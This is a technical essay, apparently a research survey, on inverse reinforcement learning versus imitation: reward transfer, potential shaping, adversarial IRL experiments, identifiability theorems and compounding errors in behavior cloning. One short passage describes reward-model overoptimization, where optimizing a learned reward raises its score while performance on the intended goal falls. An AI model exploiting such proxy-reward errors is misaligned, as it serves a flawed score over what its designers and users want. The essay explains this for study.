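# Do large pretrained policies undercut the case for inferring rewards?

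## The argument that a reward carries over where a policy does not

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal behind someone's behavior. Imitation, the simpler alternative, learns to reproduce the behavior without first inferring the goal. Since the late 1990s, advocates of inverse reinforcement learning have argued that a goal still applies when circumstances change. A driver who moves to a country with different roads still wants to arrive quickly and safely, though many old driving habits no longer work. Large language models and general-purpose robot controllers cast doubt on that argument, because they learn mostly by imitation and yet work in many situations that their training data did not cover.

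### Environments, policies and rewards

Both methods use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent (a program, a robot, an animal) can learn to act well by trial and error. The world the agent acts in, called the environment, is always in some state, and each action the agent takes is followed by a new state. The dynamics determine how likely each new state is, given the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each possible action a probability. A reward function scores states, or actions taken in states, by how well they serve the task.

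The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. Researchers often count later rewards for less, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a policy is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the field's standard name, Markov decision process, for the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount taken together. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

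In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function and a computer searches for a good policy. Writing the reward function is harder than it sounds. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for an action that takes it further away. This leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of which needs its own term and weight. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

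Demonstrations offer a way around the problem, and there are two ways to use them. Behavior cloning treats them as labeled examples and trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The first and largest stage of training a language model is behavior cloning in this sense, with the text so far as the state and the next word, or piece of a word, as the action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, meaning one under which the demonstrator's policy earns at least as much reward as any other. A planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses that reward to produce a policy.

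Comparisons can replace demonstrations as the evidence. In fine-tuning on human preferences, people look at two outputs of a model, usually two answers to the same question, and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give every output a score $r$ such that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher. This method still infers a reward and optimizes a policy against it, so a 1998 argument about learning by watching experts is relevant to how companies train chatbots now.

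The learned reward, which is the scoring that a system has fitted from data, can differ from the intended reward, which is the scoring that the people who set the task have in mind. Much of the dispute is about what happens when it does.

### Russell's question and Ng and Russell's answer

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time and in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. Part of the motivation was scientific. Biologists modeling how bees forage and economists studying people cannot look up their subjects' reward functions. Often the observer knows which considerations matter, such as speed, cost, and risk, but not their relative weights. The other part was practical, since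 a machine learning a skill from an expert might benefit from first learning what the expert is trying to achieve.

Arora and Doshi also credit Russell with the argument that a reward function still applies after the environment changes. Even a slight change, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it.

Two years later came the first algorithms, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They began by describing every reward function that could explain a given policy. Label the actions so that the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, $P_a$ the table for some other action, $I$ the identity matrix, and $R$ the list of rewards, one for each state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when,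 for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every entry. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the list of values the expert gets by starting from each state and carrying on as usual. So the condition amounts to this: in no state would switching to another action for one step lead, on average, to a better place.

Many rewards make an expert's behavior optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and treats it as a key issue for all three algorithms the paper introduces. To choose among these rewards, the paper adds two preferences that a linear program can apply. One is for rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin. The other is for small rewards, which in practice leaves most states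 with a reward of zero. Ng and Russell describe these preferences as natural heuristics, so the choice of reward rests partly on taste.

Later work often quotes the same paper's claim that the reward function, not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task."

The Gradient reproduces this wording in full. Ng and Russell offered it as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not as something they had proved. It makes three claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

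A reward can be more succinct than a policy, meaning that it takes less space to write down. In the six-square grid described below, the reward can be written as two numbers, while a policy has to list an action for every square. The difference is much larger in chess, where the reward is "checkmate the opponent" and a policy has to give a move for every possible position. But a short description can still be hard to find, and succinctness alone is no reason to expect a machine to learn the reward from fewer examples than the policy.

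Robustness and transferability both concern change, and the sentence does not make clear how they differ. A natural reading is that a robust definition survives disturbances to the same agent in the same setting, such as a slippery floor, while a transferable one is still useful to a different agent or in a different place. Arora and Doshi give examples of transfer in which a policy might have to be discarded but a learned reward can be kept. Another agent with the same goals can use the reward as it stands, and if its world contains extra states, the reward only needs to be extended to them.

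Calling a reward the "definition" of a task also assumes that the task has a suitable reward. David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks no Markov reward function exists. Suppose an agent should turn the same way in each of two rooms, either left in both or right in both. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes either turn optimal in either room, so the mixed policies are optimal too. The argument about transfer concerns the many tasks that do have a suitable reward.

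### The five premises

Neither paper lays the argument out step by step. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Stability: when the environment changes, the task stays the same, and so does the intended reward.
2. Fragility: a policy copied in the old environment does badly in the new one.
3. Recovery: the available evidence is enough to infer the reward.
4. Re-optimization: someone can compute a good policy for the new environment from that reward.
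5. Accuracy: the learned reward still gives the right scores in the situations that the new policy reaches.

From these it follows that, after the change, inferring the reward and re-optimizing gives better results than reusing the copied policy.

The argument assumes that a person's reward is stable, a premise people tend to grant without discussion. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh split the reward into a part that belongs to the task at hand and a part that the person brings to every task, and only the second stays fixed from task to task. For a self-driving car, the first part might reward a finished parallel park. The second covers courtesy to everyone else on the road, without which the car may park neatly but box in its neighbors. They also point out that if neither the task nor the environment changes, the agent can mimic the first demonstration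 forever. The case for inferring rewards therefore depends on the task or environment changing while the person's underlying purpose stays the same.

How fragile a policy is depends on which states the change affects. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) analyzes tasks that share a reward but differ in their dynamics. A near-optimal policy stays near-optimal if the dynamics are highly similar in the states that matter. Strong changes can break this, because they may repeatedly send the agent into states where the policy performs poorly. This is a milder claim than Russell's view that slight changes are likely to ruin a policy, but the two are compatible, because a slight change to an environment can have a large effect on a particular policy. For example, locking one door barely changes a building, but it matters a lot to a person whose only practiced route goes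 through that door.

Ng and Russell found that different rewards can explain the same behavior, which makes it hard to recover the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behavior, an inferred reward can't be guaranteed to transfer, even between environments with similar dynamics. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. It gives a principled account of how demonstrations arise from a reward, but several rewards can still fit the same demonstrations.

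To re-optimize a reward under new dynamics, the agent must either know those dynamics or discover them by trial and error. An article in The Gradient explains that standard reinforcement learning can do the rest once the right reward is known, but it also notes that a learner exploring at random would almost certainly crash a helicopter on its first flight. A copied policy can run without knowing or exploring the new dynamics, though it may not perform well.

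*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a common way for a reward to be inaccurate. Rewards, whether written or inferred, tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because it usually leads to something else they want. The paper constructs a simple example in which even a slight mixture of this kind leads an optimizer to a policy that does very badly on the true reward. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in performance.

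The conclusion is comparative, which is easy to lose sight of. Write $V'(\pi)$ for the average return, scored by the intended reward, that a policy $\pi$ earns in the changed environment. The argument concludes that

$$V'(\pi_{\text{re-optimized}}) > V'(\pi_{\text{copied}}).$$

The argument requires the re-optimized policy to outperform the copied one, whether its own performance is mediocre or excellent.

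The argument also depends heavily on which reward goes into the left-hand side. If the optimizer works perfectly and uses the intended reward, the re-optimized policy has, by definition, the highest $V'$ of any policy, and the copied policy can at best tie with it. If the optimizer uses a learned reward instead, that guarantee no longer holds, because the new policy is the best under a different reward and its $V'$ could be anything. So the argument may be true of the intended reward but false of a learned one, and in practice only a learned one is usually available.

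### A blocked route

An agent moves on a grid of six squares, three across and two down. It starts at the top left, and the goal is at the top right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and each attempted step gives a reward of −1. Rewards are not discounted, and a run ends at the goal or after ten steps. The short route is two steps east, for a return of 10 − 2 = 8. The long route goes south, east, east and north, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. A demonstrator takes the short route every time, and behavior cloning learns to go east along the top row.

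Now someone builds a wall on the east side of the starting square. The copied policy tries to go east, hits the wall and stays where it is, so it tries east again at every step. After ten steps its return is −10. Re-optimizing with the two numbers that define the task and a map of the new grid produces a policy that takes the long route and earns 6. The copied policy earns 16 points less because the demonstrations recorded which way to go but not why.

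A different imitator gets a map of the grid as part of its input, and its demonstrations come from thousands of grids with walls in different places. If it has learned the general pattern in how people walk around walls, it goes south, east, east and north, and also earns 6, without a reward function. Re-optimization then no longer has an advantage over imitation.

A bad learned reward can also fail to carry over. Suppose IRL, given only the short-route demonstrations, infers a reward of 5 for going east in the top row and −10 for any other move. In the open grid, this reward explains the demonstrator perfectly, since two steps east earn 10 and any other behavior earns less. With the wall in place, an agent that optimizes this reward pushes east ten times, earning 50 on the learned reward and −10 on the intended one.

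| Policy | Return in the open grid | Return with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from one grid | 8 | −10 |
| Re-optimized from the intended reward | 8 | 6 |
| Re-optimized from the bad learned reward | 8 | −10 |
| Copied from many grids, with the map as input | 8 | 6 |

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a simulated experiment very close to this one. A point had to reach a goal in a small maze. In training it had to pass the wall on the left, and at test time the researchers moved the wall so that only the way around on the right was open. They copied the expert with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer tell its behavior from the expert's. This differs from behavior cloning but also yields a policy and no usable reward. The transferred policy kept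 to the old, blocked path. So did agents retrained on learned rewards that, much like the bad reward in the grid, scored actions as well as states. Only the paper's own method, restricted to rewards that depend on the state alone, got the agent to the goal consistently.

The experiment supports the old argument, with a qualification about the kind of reward. But the copied policy had trained in only one maze, so it corresponds to the first row of the table. The result does not show how a policy from the last row would have done.

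### Two challenges

That last row is the basis of the first challenge, which disputes the premise that imitation is fragile. A policy trained in only one environment has learned nothing that would make it stop pushing against a wall. A large pretrained policy has learned to imitate people in a huge range of situations, and its input usually describes the current one through a camera image, an instruction or a page of text. A change in the environment is therefore often just a change in the input. If the policy responds sensibly, the gap that re-optimization was supposed to close may be small or absent. The grid shows only that imitation does not have to be fragile. Experiments have to establish how often large pretrained policies respond sensibly, and how far from their training data.

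The second challenge concerns accuracy and comes from experience with reward models. Errors in the learned reward do not cancel out under optimization, because a search for high scores favors the outputs that the reward model rates too highly. With enough optimization, performance on the intended reward can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. In the grid, the agent with the bad reward scored highest under that reward when it stood pushing at the wall.

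The two challenges affect opposite sides of the inequality. Wide generalization by imitation raises the return of the copied policy, and a brittle reward model lowers the return of the re-optimized one. The challenges are independent, since a perfect reward model would not make pretrained policies generalize less widely, and a pretrained policy's failure in a new kitchen would not fix a faulty reward model. Neither refutes the claim about the intended reward, which holds by definition wherever the optimization succeeds. But they could undermine the inference from that claim to the advice that engineers should infer a reward instead of copying a policy.

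## When a recovered reward works under new dynamics

The bad reward learned in the grid explained every move the demonstrator made but failed once the wall was added. Nobody would write such a reward by hand, but an algorithm given data from only one grid has little basis for ruling it out. The recovery premise therefore depends on which rewards fit a set of demonstrations and how many of those rewards still lead to good policies after the dynamics change.

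### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy and leaves their order alone. A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyzed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the present one:

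$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains. (If the run stops, the end state gets a potential of zero.) Every policy that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The calculation doesn't use the dynamics, so it holds in any environment.

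*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy look best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case. The extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, or an agent could go round the loop forever, collecting the bonus and neglecting the task.

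This result is useful to engineers who write rewards, because they can add hints that speed up learning without changing the goal. For someone inferring a reward from behavior, it means that two demonstrators with different rewards can act identically. This ambiguity is not yet a problem, because the two would also act identically after any change in the dynamics.

### The swapped exits

The damage comes from a step that is easy to miss. Many IRL methods learn a score for each state and action, with no separate entry for the state that follows. To write a shaped reward in that form, one has to average over the next states that the action leads to:

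$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

The recovered reward $\hat r$ depends on $T$, the dynamics of the environment where the demonstrations took place. If an action leads somewhere else in a new environment, $\hat r$ still includes the potential of the old destination, so the potential terms no longer cancel.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two exits. The left exit leads to a room with a prize worth 1, the right exit leads to an empty room, and the run ends after the agent visits either room. Rewards are not discounted. Let the potential of each place be the most that an agent can still earn from there: 1 in the hall, 1 in the prize room and 0 in the empty room. Under the shaped reward, going left earns $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ and going right earns $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. Collecting the prize then earns $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. An algorithm that stores rewards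 by state and action ends up with these three values.

Now someone swaps the exits, so that the prize is on the right.

| Total reward for a run | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after swap | Right, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward, attached to the prize | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward, scored by where the move leads | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The same numbers, attached to the moves | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

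Left is the best choice under all three rewards before the swap, so a demonstrator who goes left gives no evidence for one reward over another. After the swap, an agent that optimizes either of the first two goes right. An agent that optimizes the third still goes left, as a copied policy would, and finds an empty room.

Skalse and Abate (2023) note the same subtlety in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that depends only on state and action can still include shaping from any potential. Although $\Phi(s')$ varies with the next state, its average under the old dynamics depends only on the current state and action.

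### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The maze experiment that Fu and colleagues ran came out of this analysis. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two networks against each other. One is a policy $\pi$, and the other is a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the policy:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

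The discriminator learns by adjusting the score $f$, and the policy learns by choosing actions that look more like the expert's. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than $D = 1/2$ everywhere. This means that $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi(a \mid s)$, so the learned score is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. That score is a valid reward for the old environment, but it only re-expresses the expert's policy, so there is no reason to expect it to work better than the policy under new dynamics.

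To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The method keeps the term $g$, which depends only on the state, as its reward. It discards the term $h$, a potential that absorbs the shaping, after training. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, then $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues also proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must also depend only on the state to yield the right policy under all dynamics.

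The guarantee requires every state to be linked to every other, directly or through a chain of links, where two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either in one step. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that this condition is not enough when transitions are random. In their counterexample, a middle state leads with equal probability to itself and to two dead ends. All three states are linked, but the leftover potential need not be constant, because only its average over the next states is constrained. They replace the condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix, which can't be checked when the dynamics are unknown, though they expect most real environments to meet it.

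Fu and colleagues first tried the method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, and the policy computed from that reward was optimal under new transition probabilities. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the new policy was only marginally better than acting at random.

A harder test changed the agent's body. After a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant retrained on the state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy learned by generative adversarial imitation scored −58.8 and did not move forward. An ant retrained on the true reward scored 315.5, so retraining on the learned reward worked far better than imitation but achieved only about two fifths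 of the true reward's score.

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) attribute the shortfall to restricting the reward to states. Rewards for walking usually include a penalty for violent movements, which a state-only reward cannot express. Their simulated ants trained on state-only rewards moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. They returned to rewards that depend on actions and constrained the potential instead. They tied it to empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action influences its next state, and estimated it with a variational bound. They also trained the policy to stay consistent with that estimate, so that it would not settle too early on copying the demonstrations move for move.

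They repeated the disabled-ant test and the maze with the moved wall, with five runs each. Higher scores are better.

| Reward used for retraining | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.66 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.12 |
| Empowerment method, state and action | −7.01 | 348.43 |

The empowerment method reached about 80% of the best ant score. This is consistent with the proof by Fu and colleagues, which assumed that the true reward depends on the state alone, because the ant's true reward does not. But the method has no guarantee of working in a third environment. Even when the dynamics stayed the same, the state-only restriction lowered the score of Fu and colleagues' own method on a standard running task from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

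The choice of optimizer also affects whether a recovered reward transfers. Many researchers had found that adversarial IRL transferred poorly, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this partly to soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that adds a bonus for acting randomly. They proved that this bonus makes the learned reward depend partly on the old policy. They instead learned the reward with proximal policy optimization, which maximizes return without the bonus, and used soft actor-critic only for retraining in the new environment. In five transfer tests, including mazes with more walls and an ant with legs twice as long, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

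Recovered rewards can transfer, and in these tests they beat copied policies by a wide margin when the researchers had correctly guessed the form of the true reward or had found a constraint that happened to suit the task. Demonstrations from a single environment can't confirm such a guess, because if a state-only reward explains them, some reward that depends on both states and actions explains them equally well.

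### What one environment cannot guarantee

Skalse and Abate asked what IRL can guarantee without such guesses. An IRL algorithm has to assume some relation between a person's reward and their behavior, and nearly all of them assume one of three: the person always takes a best action, takes better actions with exponentially higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), or maximizes the reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy). For all three, Skalse and Abate proved that a recovered reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor differ from those of the demonstrations, even if the assumed relation is exactly right and the demonstrations are unlimited. The guarantee holds only if nothing changes except where runs begin.

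A recovered reward can fail under new dynamics even without shaping. In the hall with two exits, going left never leads to the empty room before the swap, so a learned reward can assign any number to "went left and reached the empty room" without affecting the fit. After the swap, going left does lead there. So a reward that scores next states separately, though safe against shaping, can still contain arbitrary numbers for events that the old dynamics ruled out.

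In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a small change in the dynamics can do a lot of harm, though a year earlier they had presumed it would do only a little. They measured the difference between two rewards, as judged under the new dynamics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some pairs of rewards that fit the demonstrations differ by the full 1, even if the new dynamics differ from the old in only one state. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, however small, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

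A recovered reward can fail even when the change is small, and the discount factor gives the simplest example. Shaping computed with a discount of 0.90 doesn't fully cancel for an agent that discounts by 0.91, and each step leaves behind a hundredth of the next state's potential. The demonstrations don't limit how large the potentials are, and if they are in the millions, the remainder outweighs the real reward. A slight change in where an action leads does the same kind of harm, because it is also multiplied by potentials that can be any size.

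These results are worst cases over every possible reward, and they don't show how often a sensible algorithm picks a terrible one. Algorithms usually prefer small or simple rewards, as Ng and Russell's did, and Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results may not hold if the reward is known in advance to belong to a narrower class. The state-only guarantee is an example. The results do show that a reward does not automatically carry over to new dynamics.

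### Demonstrations under different dynamics

There is another way to remove the ambiguity, which is to watch the same person, with the same goal, in more than one environment. The hall shows how this works. Let $\ell$ and $\rho$ be the scores for going left and right, and let $p$ and $n$ be the rewards in the prize room and the empty room. A demonstrator who goes left before the swap and right after it tells us that

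$$\ell + p > \rho + n \quad\text{and}\quad \rho + p > \ell + n.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the scores for the moves and leaves $p > n$. The prize room is therefore worth more than the empty one, which we could not have concluded from either demonstration alone.

Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) developed the general version, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) set out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Assume that the expert maximizes reward plus a randomness bonus. Exact knowledge of the expert's policy in one environment then fixes a state-action reward up to shaping, with one free number for each of the $|S|$ states. A second environment leaves open its own family of $|S|$ free numbers, and the true reward has to fit both. If $P^0$ and $P^1$ are the two tables of transition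 probabilities, and $E$ is a matrix that copies each state's potential to all of its actions, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\,] = 2|S| - 1.$$

It holds when the two families overlap only in rewards that are the same everywhere. The demonstrations then determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice, and the reward transfers to any dynamics.

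Exact knowledge of a policy is a demanding assumption, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample in which a recovered reward can fail without it. There are two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. In both training environments, the next state is almost entirely random, whatever the expert does. In one of them, one action in one state shifts the odds very slightly, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But the expert behaves nearly the same as someone with the opposite goal would. An algorithm with a finite number of demonstrations could therefore settle on the reversed reward, which fits them almost perfectly. An agent that optimizes that reward in a third environment, where actions do have an effect, heads for the wrong state.

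Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a graded one, based on the angles between the two families of free numbers. They prove that two experts in sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers approximately to any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee for one environment, however small the change. Both results hold because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards within fixed bounds, so the potentials can't grow without limit.

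If different environments are what matters, it makes sense to choose them well. The learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed list of environments and can ask the expert for a demonstration in any of them. It first asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it always chooses the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

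After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward instead of the true one falls roughly as $1/n$ in every environment on the list, and the length of the list affects only the first phase. Environments outside the list may have a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some parts of the reward may make no difference in any listed environment.

In one experiment, the list held 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without the opening phase, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in order did with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. In these mazes the expert wanders evenly, which shows that the non-goal squares all have the same reward.

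The assumptions are strong. There are finitely many states and actions, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert wants the same thing in every environment and acts optimally apart from a known degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert falls somewhat short of optimal, the added error is proportional to the shortfall. They leave larger problems and neural-network rewards to future work.

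### Variety helps policies too

Villin and colleagues also ran imitation methods on the same problems, and this comparison bears most directly on the old argument. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states, then tested it in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss (lower is better). In the "uniform" setting, the ten training environments all differed to a similar degree. In the "arbitrary" setting, some revealed nearly the same information about the reward, while others were distinct.

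| Method | Uniform | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in ten environments, taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in ten environments, chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Imitation across many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When the demonstrations came from only one environment, a learned reward did slightly worse than a copied policy, even though the researchers computed a new optimal policy from the reward for each new environment and ran the copied policy unchanged. This result may not hold generally, because the problems were small and artificial and the rewards lacked the state-only structure that helped Fu and colleagues' ant. But it is what one would expect from the theory.

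In the uniform setting, data from varied environments cut the loss from the learned reward by more than four fifths. Imitation got most of the same improvement, with its loss falling from about 15 to about 5 using a single policy for all 1,000 environments. In the arbitrary setting, variety did not help imitation, and the actively learned reward had about half of imitation's loss. So reward inference still does better when both methods have varied data, but how much better depends heavily on which environments the data cover.

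The theorems require data from one expert with one reward in several known environments. The data used to pretrain large policies is varied, but it mixes the aims of millions of people and seldom records the dynamics, so it is hard to extract a single reward from it. Training a policy doesn't require a single reward, only enough examples of what people do in different circumstances.

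## Why copying was expected to fail, and what training on many environments changes

A policy trained by behavior cloning can fail even in the environment where the demonstrations were collected, because its own mistakes take it to states the expert never visited. It can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. These two problems make up most of the theoretical case for the fragility premise, although neither requires the environment to change.

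### Compounding errors

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, who almost always stays in the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car toward the edge, where the network has seen few examples and steers less reliably, and the next error takes the car further out. Each error changes what the network sees next, which doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning.

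Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of steps on which the copier departs from the expert's action, measured in the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

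$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The copier departs from the expert at some point in the run with probability at most $T\epsilon$. It may never recover after that, but its loss is at most 1 on each of $T$ steps, or $T$ in total. Multiplying $T\epsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound, $T^2\epsilon$.

With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is also the maximum loss for any run. If the loss grew only linearly with the number of steps, the bound would be 1. A copier reaches a loss of 100 if it always errs on the first step and never recovers, even though it would have matched the expert on the other 99. A more typical copier, with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, goes wrong in about 63 percent of runs and has an average loss of about 37 across all runs.

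The loss is quadratic only because the copier may not recover from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over right after it, and $\epsilon$ now counts mistakes in the states that the copier reaches. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows linearly. In the paper's algorithm, DAgger, researchers run the copier, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, add the answers to the training set and train again. This requires an expert who can answer questions, so the method can't be used with text that people wrote years ago.

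### When the horizon stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra found in 2024 that cloning can do without the extra questions if the actions are discrete. They studied the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the copier gave to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a learner that chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and sees $n$ complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

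$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the copier's distribution of whole runs is from the expert's. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and 1, the copier earns on average at most $D$ less than the expert. The formula does not include the horizon, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 5 percent, $D$ is at most about 0.06 whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

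The reason is that the log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole run. A policy that often strays gives too little probability to the runs the expert produced, so its log loss is higher than that of a policy that doesn't stray. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes an error rate as given. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and with enough examples the error rate falls to offset the longer horizon.

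The result assumes that one of the candidate policies is the expert's. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the horizon matters again if none is. Even when some candidate lies within a small distance $\eta$ of the expert, next-token prediction can pick one whose squared distance from the expert is on the order of $\eta^2 T$. They also proved that for every objective that sums a loss over steps, the penalty grows at least in proportion to $T$. A better estimator exists, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

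Such mismatches are common, because experts often know or remember something that the copier can't see. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes people teleoperating a simulated robot to open a drawer, who pause at the handle for several steps while nothing visible changes. A policy that sees only the present image can't tell how long it has already waited, so at every step it assigns some probability to waiting and the rest to moving.

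### Continuous actions

Text consists of discrete tokens, but a robot's joint angles are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why the log-loss result doesn't carry over. From $n$ examples, a learner can come within about $1/n$ of a smooth function, but it has no chance of matching the expert's exact number at a new point, so it is always wrong by the right-or-wrong measure behind the earlier theorems. In practice, it makes a small error at every step, and its performance depends on whether those errors grow.

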